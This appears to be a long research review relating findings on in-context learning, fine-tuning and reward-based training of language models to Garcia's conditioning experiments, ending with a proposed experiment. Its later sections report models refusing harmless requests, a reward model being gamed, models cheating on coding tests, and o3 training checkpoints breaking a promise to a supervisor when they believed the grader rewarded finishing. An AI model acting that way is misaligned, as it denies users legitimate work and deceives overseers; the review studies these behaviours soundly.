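The closest match to Garcia's design comes from *in-context learning*, in which a user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts whose examples fitted two rules equally well. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on the opinion or on the topic. A positive restaurant review shows which rule the model has picked up, because the opinion rule labels it 1 and the topic rule labels it 0.

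Each prompt had sixteen examples, eight for each label. The researchers tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the rules gave different labels, and averaged the results over three sets of prompts. They used two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020: the base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had further training in following instructions. With 0 and 1 as labels, both models generally labelled reviews by their opinion rather than their topic, length or punctuation, which so far shows only a general preference for one cue.

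The researchers then replaced 0 and 1 with words that named one of the rules. The table gives results for text-davinci-002 on pairs of sentences, where the usual task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. In each row, a different rule competed with that task. The figures are the percentages of answers that followed the competing rule. The remaining answers followed the usual task.

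| Competing rule | Labels 0 and 1 | Words naming the competing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 39.5 | 97.7 |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3 | 22.8 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 39.2 | 36.0 |

The order of the cues reverses in the top two rows. With neutral labels, the model relied mostly on whether one sentence followed from the other, but with genre words it relied almost entirely on genre. Words naming the usual task had the opposite effect, raising that task's share by an average of 7.1 percentage points across three kinds of dataset, so the pattern has the form of a double dissociation.

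The bottom three rows show that the effect depended on the particular pair of word and feature. "Short" and "long" describe a rule about length as plainly as "fiction" describes one about genre, but they did not help the model follow it. Si and colleagues suggest that genre words worked because their meanings resemble the content of the texts, whereas length and shared words have little to do with what a sentence means.

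However, the labels in the genre result may simply be hints about what the user wants. A person asked to sort passages into boxes marked "government" and "fiction" would also sort by genre, even if they could easily learn another rule. The experiment also compared two kinds of label, with examples present in both cases, so it does not show how much the model learned from the examples and how much it would have done with the label words alone. For a Garcia-type bias, the label would have to change how fast the model learns from the examples. It would also have to be a consequence, such as a penalty, but here it was just the answer to copy.

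Hints of this kind can still have a larger effect than evidence. Replacing half of the examples with ones that fitted only the less usual rule made text-davinci-002 follow that rule 21.1 points more often on average. Changing the label words instead, and leaving the examples ambiguous, produced an increase of 24.4 points.

The two versions of GPT-3 also started with different preferences. With neutral labels, the base model followed genre in 88% or 89% of its answers, while the instruction-trained model did so in 29% or 40%. This fits the idea that training history sets the preference, but the versions differed in both pretraining data and later training, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

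### Labels with their meanings reversed

Other researchers have kept a single rule and changed which word goes with which answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that giving the examples in a prompt random labels lowered performance only slightly. A model trained on millions of reviews evidently does not need a prompt to learn that praise goes with "positive". But random labels teach no alternative rule, so this result cannot show whether a model could learn one.

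Examples with reversed labels demonstrate an alternative rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models up to eight examples in which, for instance, every positive review was labeled NEG and every negative one POS. The models were small by current standards, with 1 to 12 billion weights. After eight reversed examples, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the reversed answer for 52.6% of film-review sentences in one dataset and 51.6% of reviews in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

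Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot override the meanings of labels at this scale, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. The rate does not support that conclusion because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible with two labels. A model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly would also score zero.

Without examples, Llama labelled 90.4% of the film-review sentences correctly, so 9.6% of its answers already matched the reversed rule. Eight examples with reversed labels raised that share to 52.6%, a gain of 43 points. Eight correctly labelled examples raised ordinary accuracy to 92.5%, a gain of about 2 points. The model had a strong existing association, but these results do not show that it learned the reversed pairs more slowly, because the natural pairs had almost no room to improve.

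Reversed examples were still gaining influence when the experiment stopped. Accuracy on the sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 points with one example and by more than 40 with eight. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model learned reversed sentiment labels for financial sentences, but it needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including two with only about 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks such as spotting hate speech. How well a model learns reversed labels seems to depend on the task and the number of examples as well as its size.

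Reversed-label studies also produce the crossed table, but it reflects existing associations rather than a readiness to form new ones. A positive review is a better cue for "POS" than a negative review is, and the reverse is true for "NEG", because of what the words already mean.

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the vocabulary of conditioning. In a third of its 300 test items, a prompt repeatedly pairs a cue, such as a keyword or a file type, with a consequence, such as a failed tool call. The cue returns after some unrelated conversation, and a judge checks whether the model's first action takes account of what happened before. Across the benchmark, the 17 models did much worse when they had to hold back a response (17.6%) than when they had to favour one (75.0%). Holding back a response may simply be harder. The researchers did not pair the same cues with different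 consequences, so the gap provides little evidence about selective association.

### What fine-tuning inherits

Garcia's rats changed for weeks after their training, and the nearest equivalent in a language model is fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives what a very simple network carries over from pretraining to fine-tuning. Each input feature has its own path to a single output, and the strength of feature *d* is a product of weights from two layers. After pretraining, the researchers keep the first layer, apart from an adjustment described below, and reset the second. They then fine-tune the network until it fits the new data exactly.

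Usually many solutions fit, and training picks the one with the smallest total cost. Pretraining can change the cost of using each feature. At one extreme the cost of a solution is

Σ *β*_d² / |*β*_d^pre|

where *β*_d^pre is the strength of feature *d* after pretraining and *β*_d is its strength after fine-tuning. Suppose two features always appear together in the new data, and their pretrained strengths are 4 and 1. The cheapest solution gives them 80% and 20% of the work. If the cost did not depend on pretraining, each would get half.

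How much pretraining matters depends on the size of the initial weights. The theory distinguishes four situations:

1. The network prefers solutions with few features, whatever it learned in pretraining.
2. It reuses pretrained features but has no preference for using few of them.
3. It does neither.
4. It does some of both.

The researchers proved that a network cannot have both preferences at full strength. They also tested the theory by pretraining an image-recognition network on 98 classes and fine-tuning it on two others, using fifty random choices of classes. Changing the size of the initial weights affected how well the network learned the new classes, broadly as the theory predicted.

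This supports part of the case for preparedness, since a feature that was useful in pretraining can be easier to use again. But the formula for how hard a feature is to use includes the size of *β*_d^pre and nothing about the new outcome, so a feature that is easy to use for one outcome is easy to use for all of them. On its own, the theory predicts the pattern in which A is easier throughout.

The researchers report in a footnote that they adjusted the first layer after pretraining to remove a further bias, towards features that kept the same sign. Without the adjustment, a feature that used to push the output up would be easier to learn as a predictor of a high output than of a low one. If cue A had pushed the output up and cue B had pushed it down, A should have the advantage for high outputs and B for low ones, which is a crossed pattern. Anguita and colleagues had good reason to remove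 this bias, since they wanted to isolate the effect of shared features, but it is more relevant to Garcia's question than that effect is.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze also found differences between cues, in an experiment on real language models. They started from facts a model already knew, such as the continent of each city, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the cities, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can get Munich right only by using what it knows about the two cities.

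They did this for 70 relations in eleven models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a simple classifier could recover the original answer from weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. This *linear readability* strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over to untrained cases, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the facts, how common the subjects were in text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. So a model can recall a fact reliably and still generalize poorly from new labels based on it.

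Linear readability resembles the availability that Hermann and colleagues varied in image networks, except that here the readability came from pretraining. The evidence is correlational, since nobody made a relation more readable and tested whether the model then generalised better.

The researchers reran all 70 relations in one model, replacing the animal names with words from thirteen other categories, to see whether the result depended on the labels. The relations' order of difficulty hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.97), which is evidence that some relations are easier in general and against selective association.

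However, the researchers assigned the labels at random and excluded words closely related to a relation's subjects or answers, which removed the kind of match that made "fiction" a good label for genre. The result shows that cues keep their order when every label is equally arbitrary, but the test did not cover labels that suit one cue better than another.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the pairs it had already got right at least once, and 11.4 to learn the others. It may have learned the first group faster because it already associated those terms weakly with their numbers. Each term had only one number, so the researchers could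 not tell whether the advantage came from the pair alone or partly from the term.

### An arbitrary word as a cue for reasoning

The strongest contrary evidence comes from another October 2026 study, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues), which suggests that almost any word can become an effective cue if the training data pair it with the right behaviour. The researchers supplied the first two tokens (pieces of text) of a model's answer and let the model write the rest. When they made Olmo-3-7B begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with rewards to solve such problems reached 75%.

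The word "okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late stage of the model's pretraining. To test whether this pairing mattered, the researchers repeated that stage on a smaller scale from an earlier copy of the model, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random seed the same.

| Training data | Opening word | MATH-500 accuracy |
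|---|---|---|
| Original | Chicken | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | Chicken | 37.2% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | Okay | 38.3% |
| As above, with "Okay" then placed before questions | Okay | 0.2% |

Accuracy was lower than in the released model because this training used a tenth as much data. Before the change, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" invented a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, it solved the problem it had been given and still used "chicken" to mean the bird in other contexts.

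"Okay" kept its effect even though the word no longer appeared in this stage of training, probably because the model had learned the link earlier. To remove the effect, the researchers had to pair the word with something else. They put it before questions in short question-and-answer documents, and the model then responded to "Okay" by writing another question.

The results were similar for instructions. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. Accuracy with "Think step by step" was 15%.

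These results count against the idea that a cue must have a suitable meaning. They fit Kimble's claim about what can be learned at all, but they do not test equal associability, because the researchers compared the words only after 10 billion tokens of training. "Chicken" might have needed many more pairings than a word like "so" or "well" to reach the same accuracy, as an unprepared association would on Seligman's scale. The researchers also did not make a two-by-two comparison, which would have required training both words with both behaviours from the same starting point.

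The finding may not extend to every model. Wang and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. They note that the models they retrained had many reasoning examples with similar openings in their earlier training data, which may have made the effect unusually strong.

### Refusals and rebuttals tied to wording

Small details in how an answer opened also affected safety. Olmo gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests when its answer began with "Okay" after a blank line, and to 42.4% when the spacing and punctuation around the word were different.

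Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chunky Post-Training* how developers can create such links by accident. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for it from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. If the requests in a collection share incidental wording, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that wording appears. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

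The researchers found these cases with an automated search that combined prompt features at random. One model wrote prompts with those features, and another scored the responses for a chosen fault. The search then favoured the features that had produced the highest scores. For four of the seven models tested, all 75 prompts from the search for unwarranted refusals led to such a refusal.

The 100% figure comes from prompts that the search selected because they caused failures, so it doesn't measure how often these models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. A low figure may mean that the search worked poorly on that model. The failures were at least repeatable, since the best prompts kept causing them in tens of percent of attempts, even when reworded.

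To trace the causes, the researchers studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data is public. For a given faulty response, they found the 1,000 responses in the data with the most similar descriptions and counted which features the matching requests shared. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unnecessary code when a request used formal language. The formal word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of coding exercises.

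A match like this is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the data and retrained the model. Tülu 3 tended to deny true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he had not. Its training data included about 250 questions of the same form with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, which the correct responses rejected. Removing these examples made the model deny fewer true inventions, as did adding examples that accepted true ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

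The experiment shows that the data caused the fault, but the cause looks more like predictivity than preparedness. In the training data, the form of the question predicted a denial, and formal language predicted code. The model learned these pairings from the data, much as the flies in Dunlap and Stephens's experiment came to favour whichever cue had been reliable. Murray and colleagues did not test whether the model would have learned the opposite pairings, formal language with denials and questions about inventions with code, as easily from the same number of examples.

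Such links can outlast later training. In one collection of mathematics problems, many requests used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many answers called software that the model Tülu 3 cannot run. When researchers added LaTeX to other problems, the model used the software's name and commands 50% more often, invented the results and made more mistakes. The habit remained after later training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, although the researchers did not test whether a penalty from another source would remove it.

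## Feedback channels in AI training: does the source of a penalty matter?

A developer who wanted to stop Tülu 3 from calling software it cannot run could penalise the habit through several channels. An automatic check could fail any answer containing the software's commands, human raters could give such answers low ratings, or a reviewer could explain in writing what was wrong. Garcia's rats associated illness and shock with different cues, and a model might likewise learn about different features of its answers from a failed check than from a low rating. However, the usual calculations in reward-based training make this unlikely.

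### Many sources, one number

The simplest rule for learning from reward, known as REINFORCE, changes a model's weights *θ* after each scored output:

Δ*θ* = η (*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives output *y* to prompt *x*, and ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. *R* is the score, and *b* is a baseline, often the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. Any score below *b* therefore acts as a penalty.

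If several channels score the output, the developer can combine them in a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Suppose a program's reward is the average of a unit-test score and a human rating, each from 0 to 1, and the baseline is 0.7. A program that passes the tests but gets the lowest rating receives 0.5, as would the same program if it failed the tests but got the highest rating. Either way the update is −0.2η ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*), so the model's weights change identically whether the tests or the person caused the penalty.

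The small network that learned about flavours and lights had separate outputs for illness and shock, so it could acquire a different learning rate for each pair of cue and consequence. A network can't do this when all penalties are combined into a total score, because every penalty then becomes the same consequence.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained copies of a small language model on a game. The model answered A or B twice, and usually earned a reward of 1 for answering B and then A. Answering B first also carried a penalty of 0.2. The training program subtracted the penalty from the reward and calculated the update from the total, so a rewarded play had the same effect as a reward of 0.8 with no penalty.

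The source can still matter indirectly. Two channels may penalise different outputs or different parts of an output, and one may supply text as well as a score. Developers may also train separate reward or value models on each channel's feedback. The model's behaviour may also depend on how it represents its graders.

### Which outputs each channel penalises

Averaged over the outputs a model produces, channel *c* contributes the following to the update:

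η *w*_c Cov(*r*_c, ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*))

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. A channel contributes nothing on average if its scores are unrelated to what the model wrote. Otherwise, it pushes the model towards the features shared by the outputs it scores highly.

Suppose half of a model's programs work and, independently, half contain helpful comments. Unit tests score only whether a program works, while a rater who cannot run the code scores only the comments. Training on the tests will make working programs more common, and training on the ratings will make helpful comments more common. Even a learner with no preferences would produce this double dissociation, because working code predicts one score and helpful comments predict the other.

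Schulz's experiment shows that what a model learns depends heavily on which outputs receive a score. It borrowed the *yoked* design from research on learned helplessness, in which two animals receive the same shocks but only one can end them. Two copies of a model received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's answers determined those rewards. Across eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The penalty still depended on the yoked copies' own answers, and they learned to avoid it. They answered A both times in 2,369 plays, compared with 23 plays for the copies with control.

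Each copy then learned a new version of the game. The expected score of the copies with control rose by 4.02 percentage points more than that of their yoked twins, and they gained more in all eight pairs. Copies with control also learned faster in a second experiment, in which Schulz fixed the answers in advance so that both copies in a pair trained on the same ones. How rewards are matched to outputs can therefore affect a model's later learning as well as its current behavior. But Schulz varied whether the rewards depended on the answers, and did not compare rewards from different sources.

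A study of how children learn grammar did compare sources. Caregivers seldom correct grammar outright, but their responses may still carry information about it. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, turned four kinds of response into scores for small language models:

- **Structural alignment:** the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure, as when "Mommy eats too" follows "I eat".
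- **Communicative feedback:** the caregiver acknowledges the child ("okay") or asks for clarification ("what?").
- **Semantic contingency:** the caregiver keeps to the child's topic and meaning.
- **Affective feedback:** the caregiver responds warmly rather than neutrally.

The researchers trained two-layer networks on 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of speech addressed to children. For each kind of feedback, they used recorded conversations to train a reward model that predicted, from a child's utterance, how favourable the caregiver's response would be. They then fine-tuned copies of the networks on each reward model's scores, with three random seeds each for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating sentences. They used a separate program to classify the generated sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table gives the estimated change in the probability of a grammatical sentence, in percentage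 points, compared with networks that were only pretrained. It leaves out the smallest networks, whose results were erratic.

| Feedback | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback, both kinds | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Clarification requests only | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements only | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
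| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effect of acknowledgements was not statistically significant, and neither was that of combined communicative feedback at 10 million words.

The networks had the same pretraining and learned by the same method, yet different feedback moved their grammar in opposite directions, probably because the reward models favoured different sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward for semantic contingency may have favoured faulty sentences, because caregivers often repair a child's faulty sentence while keeping its meaning. Affective feedback made the networks' sentences longer, and semantic contingency increased their use of content words. None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved results on standard tests that compare a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The networks may therefore have changed what they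 tended to produce without learning new rules.

The kind of feedback can therefore matter a great deal, even if every kind is given as a number. But Liu and colleagues did not make two features of a sentence equally predictive of every score, so the differences in the table may come entirely from what each reward model scored highly.

### Blame for part of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the update is a sum over tokens:

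Δ*θ* = η Σ *A*ₜ ∇ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

where *A*ₜ is the credit or blame for token *t*. A unit test gives one verdict on the whole answer, so in the simplest methods every token gets the same *A*ₜ. If only the eighth step of a ten-step solution is wrong, the penalty falls on all ten. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) gives examples from mathematics training in which an answer marked wrong was nearly correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. Penalising every part of such an answer, it argues, is suboptimal.

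Over many attempts, the good steps in a failed answer should also appear in successful ones, where rewards will offset the penalties. Until then, the penalty can also discourage any other property of the failed answer, such as a formal tone. If a reviewer marks the eighth step as wrong, the developer can penalise that step alone. Revusky similarly argued that animals can learn about delayed illness because few cues compete for the association. A penalty on one step could therefore teach a model about a different feature than an equally severe penalty on the whole answer.

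Some methods train a second network, called a value model, to predict the final score while the answer is being written, and use its predictions as the baseline. Giving each channel its own value model does not by itself preserve information about which channel a penalty came from, because the separate gaps between score and prediction still add up to the gap between the total score and the total prediction.

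The source does matter if the developer rescales each channel before adding it to the rest. Suppose 1% of programs fail a security check and 50% fail a speed test, and the developer subtracts each channel's average from its score, then divides by that channel's standard deviation. A failed security check then counts as −0.99/0.0995, or about −10, while a failed speed test counts as −0.5/0.5, or −1. The security check therefore has a stronger effect on learning about every feature of the program. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this would be a larger *b*ₖ, which speeds up learning without changing which cue is learned first.

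### Penalties and rewards

To compare a penalty with a reward, which might seem as different as illness and shock, suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first answer is wrong. The model computes these probabilities from three numbers called logits, and raising an answer's logit makes that answer more likely. The table shows how one update changes the logits, before multiplying by the learning rate, when a wrong answer scores −1, a right answer scores +1, and no baseline is subtracted.

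| Answer given | Score | Logit of first | Logit of second | Logit of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Second | +1 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Third | +1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The penalty lowers the probability of the first answer and raises those of the others in proportion to their existing values, so the second gains three times as much as the third. Which answer the model gives instead therefore depends on its earlier training. Rewarding the second answer makes the third less likely, even though the third is also right.

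This difference disappears when the updates are averaged over many samples. The model gives the first answer 60% of the time, so penalties alone change the logits by an average of −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Rewards alone produce the same averages, with the second answer rewarded 30% of the time and the third 10%. The averages match because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. In this respect penalties and rewards are much less distinct than illness and shock. If they have different effects in practice, the cause must be the limited number of samples or some other detail of the training method.

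Real training does use few samples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem in a batch. One copy learned only from its correct answers, another only from its incorrect ones, and a third from both by GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 256 attempts.

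| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with rewards alone improved the first attempt but made the answers less varied, so further attempts helped less. Training with penalties alone improved the first attempt about as much and kept the variety. This fits the example of the three answers, where rewarding one right answer made the other right answer less likely. The AIME figures are uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 43.3% and 53.3% is just three problems.

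The research group Geodesic describes a related effect in a toy model. If two strategies earn the same reward, the model samples the more probable one more often, so training reinforces it more until it dominates. With few samples, chance in the first steps can determine which strategy dominates. Penalties don't fully prevent this, because they also increase the likelier alternative's probability faster.

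Researchers had disagreed before about whether a model should learn from its failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) cites some who would discard failed attempts and others who found that penalizing them speeds up learning. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared rewards and penalties on three models and found that each model needed both. One model began guessing answers without working them out when trained only on rewards, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on penalties. On a model of the kind Zhu and colleagues had used, penalties alone did no better than rewards and penalties together when the model had 32 attempts.

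Both groups got good results by giving penalties more weight than rewards. Zhu and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, while Tang and colleagues found that a reward-to-penalty ratio of 0.5 worked best among ratios from 0.2 to 5. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the part of the update due to below-average answers was closer in direction to the whole update (28.0 degrees away) than the part due to above-average answers (40.5 degrees). It concludes that errors largely set the direction of learning. However, the part due to above-average answers was larger, so the angles alone do not show that penalties had more effect.

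In the experiments by Zhu's and Tang's groups, an automatic check of the final answer produced both the penalties and the rewards. The results are relevant to how a developer should use a channel's scores, but they don't show whether a penalty from another channel would teach the model something different.

### Written criticism compared with a score

A reviewer's written criticism can contain much more information than a numerical score. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from such criticism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted a problem, a much larger model wrote a critique, and the smaller model tried again. One method, self-distillation, made good second attempts more likely as first attempts, so that the model could later do without the critique. Another, feedback modelling, also trained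 the model to predict the critique. The table compares each method's percentage of correct first attempts with that of ordinary GRPO, which used only scores.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

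The gains were large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. A simpler procedure, which let the model read the critique and rewarded both attempts, was not enough on most tasks. With it, first attempts at Knights and Knaves scored 35.2%. The main exception was the puzzle Binary Matrix, where the simpler procedure reached 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training on scores alone and about 98% for each of the two new methods.

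The researchers also replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the critique's content must have helped. Some of that content may have been knowledge of how to solve the puzzle, since the critic had 235 billion weights and the learner 8 billion. The experiment therefore compares feedback that contains more information with feedback that contains less, and the result would probably be similar whoever had written the critique.

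Written feedback can matter even when the model in training receives only a number. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. A reward model trained to imitate the expert scored the stories during training. One version of the reward model learned from the expert's written assessments, including the scores, and another learned from a similar number of scores alone.

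With the scores-only version, training went wrong within 200 steps each time, even after the researchers updated the reward model with fresh scores from the expert. The story-writing model kept earning high scores from the reward model while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. The version that had learned from written assessments was much more robust. The stories eventually improved by 39 points out of 100, as much as when the expert scored every story.

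In both cases the story-writing model received one number per story, but different stories received the high numbers. The reward model may also learn some cues more easily than others. If it ties human disapproval to a story's length more readily than to its plot, the model it trains will learn the same mistake.

The version trained on assessments wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other predicted the score directly, so the reasoning may have helped as much as the richer feedback did. Ye and Benton also ran each method with only one or two random seeds.

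*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to generate responses conditioned on written comments, without first turning the comments into scores. Because the model reads the comments themselves, it could learn to respond differently to different critics if their writing styles revealed who they were. The source of the feedback would then affect learning directly.

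### What a model believes about its graders

Ordinary training by reward can also give a model information about the source of its scores. For example, a coding exercise may include a file that shows how a program will grade the answer. Because that file is part of the prompt *x*, the grader's identity is a cue, and an update can strengthen or weaken a behaviour specifically when such a file is present.

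In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for *reward-seeking*, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves like one that tries to satisfy its users as long as the grader rewards what users want.

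The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used single quotation marks when writing code, to see whose preference had more influence.

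They repeated this with three features of coding style and four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. The models came from four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which used rewards to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages favored the grader more strongly over each other authority. The results changed much less between stages when the conflict did not involve the grader.

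The researchers also tested whether a model would stay honest when honesty kept it from finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Belief: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Belief: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
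|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late model already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the main change is the fall to 9% in the copy that believed the grader valued honesty. A late model may behave honestly mainly because it expects a grader to reward honesty.

The method worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to favor a particular party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which on average slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than on others. But a separate test points the same way. After another group trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests, the grader's preference shifted the model's choice between two ways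 of building a list by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

These results suggest one way the source of a penalty could matter despite the arithmetic. A model might learn from a penalty that a particular grader dislikes a behaviour, and then avoid the behaviour only where it expects that grader. Højmark and colleagues raise this as a possible reason safety training may work less well on reward-seeking models. This possibility resembles Garcia's view that shocked rats came to fear the spout that clicked, while ill rats disliked the sweet taste wherever they met it.

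A score cannot easily correct such a habit, because the score usually depends on what a model does, not why. In another of Geodesic's toy models, a well-intentioned strategy and a badly intentioned one earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. Whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training scores look the same either way. The group stresses that toy models don't prove that large language models learn this way.

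Højmark and colleagues came closest to varying both the cue and the source, by combining each of their three coding features with each pair of authorities. The results were highly correlated across the features, with no sign that, for example, quotation marks were easier to tie to the grader and loops to the users. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen features with no natural connection to any authority, and the models learned the preferences from documents rather than from penalties. Liu and colleagues trained with different channels but did not control which features predicted the scores. None of these studies trained a network on the same two cues with penalties from two different channels, so they did not test whether the channel changes which cue a network learns best.

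## How to run Garcia's test on a neural network

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no published experiment that crossed two cues with two kinds of penalty in a neural network. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist. Parts of such an experiment do exist. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) uses tests from animal research to compare forms of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. The tests include blocking, overshadowing and extinction (the fading of a learned response once the consequence stops), but none varies the kind of consequence. Si and colleagues gave a model two equally predictive features and varied the label words, but the labels were answers to copy, not penalties.

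The following design is a proposal, and its scores are invented. Two cues, A and B, occur together in every penalised episode, so they predict the penalty equally well. One copy of a network receives penalty P, and a twin with the same starting weights receives penalty Q. The experimenter then tests both copies with A alone and with B alone. Garcia and Koelling likewise trained their poisoned rats on taste, light and clicks together, then tested taste separately from the light and clicks.

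### A model that checks programs

Suppose a small language model reads a short program and answers with one word, "submit" or "rewrite". Cue A is a line that imports a library with the made-up name "velmo". Cue B is a comment that addresses the reader as "captain". Penalty P is a failed automatic test, and penalty Q is a bad verdict from a human reader. A model with a bias like the rats' might tie the library to the failed test and the comment to the bad verdict.

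The experimenter scripts the outcomes, so neither cue really affects whether a program works or pleases anyone.

| Program | Answer | Copy trained with P | Copy trained with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
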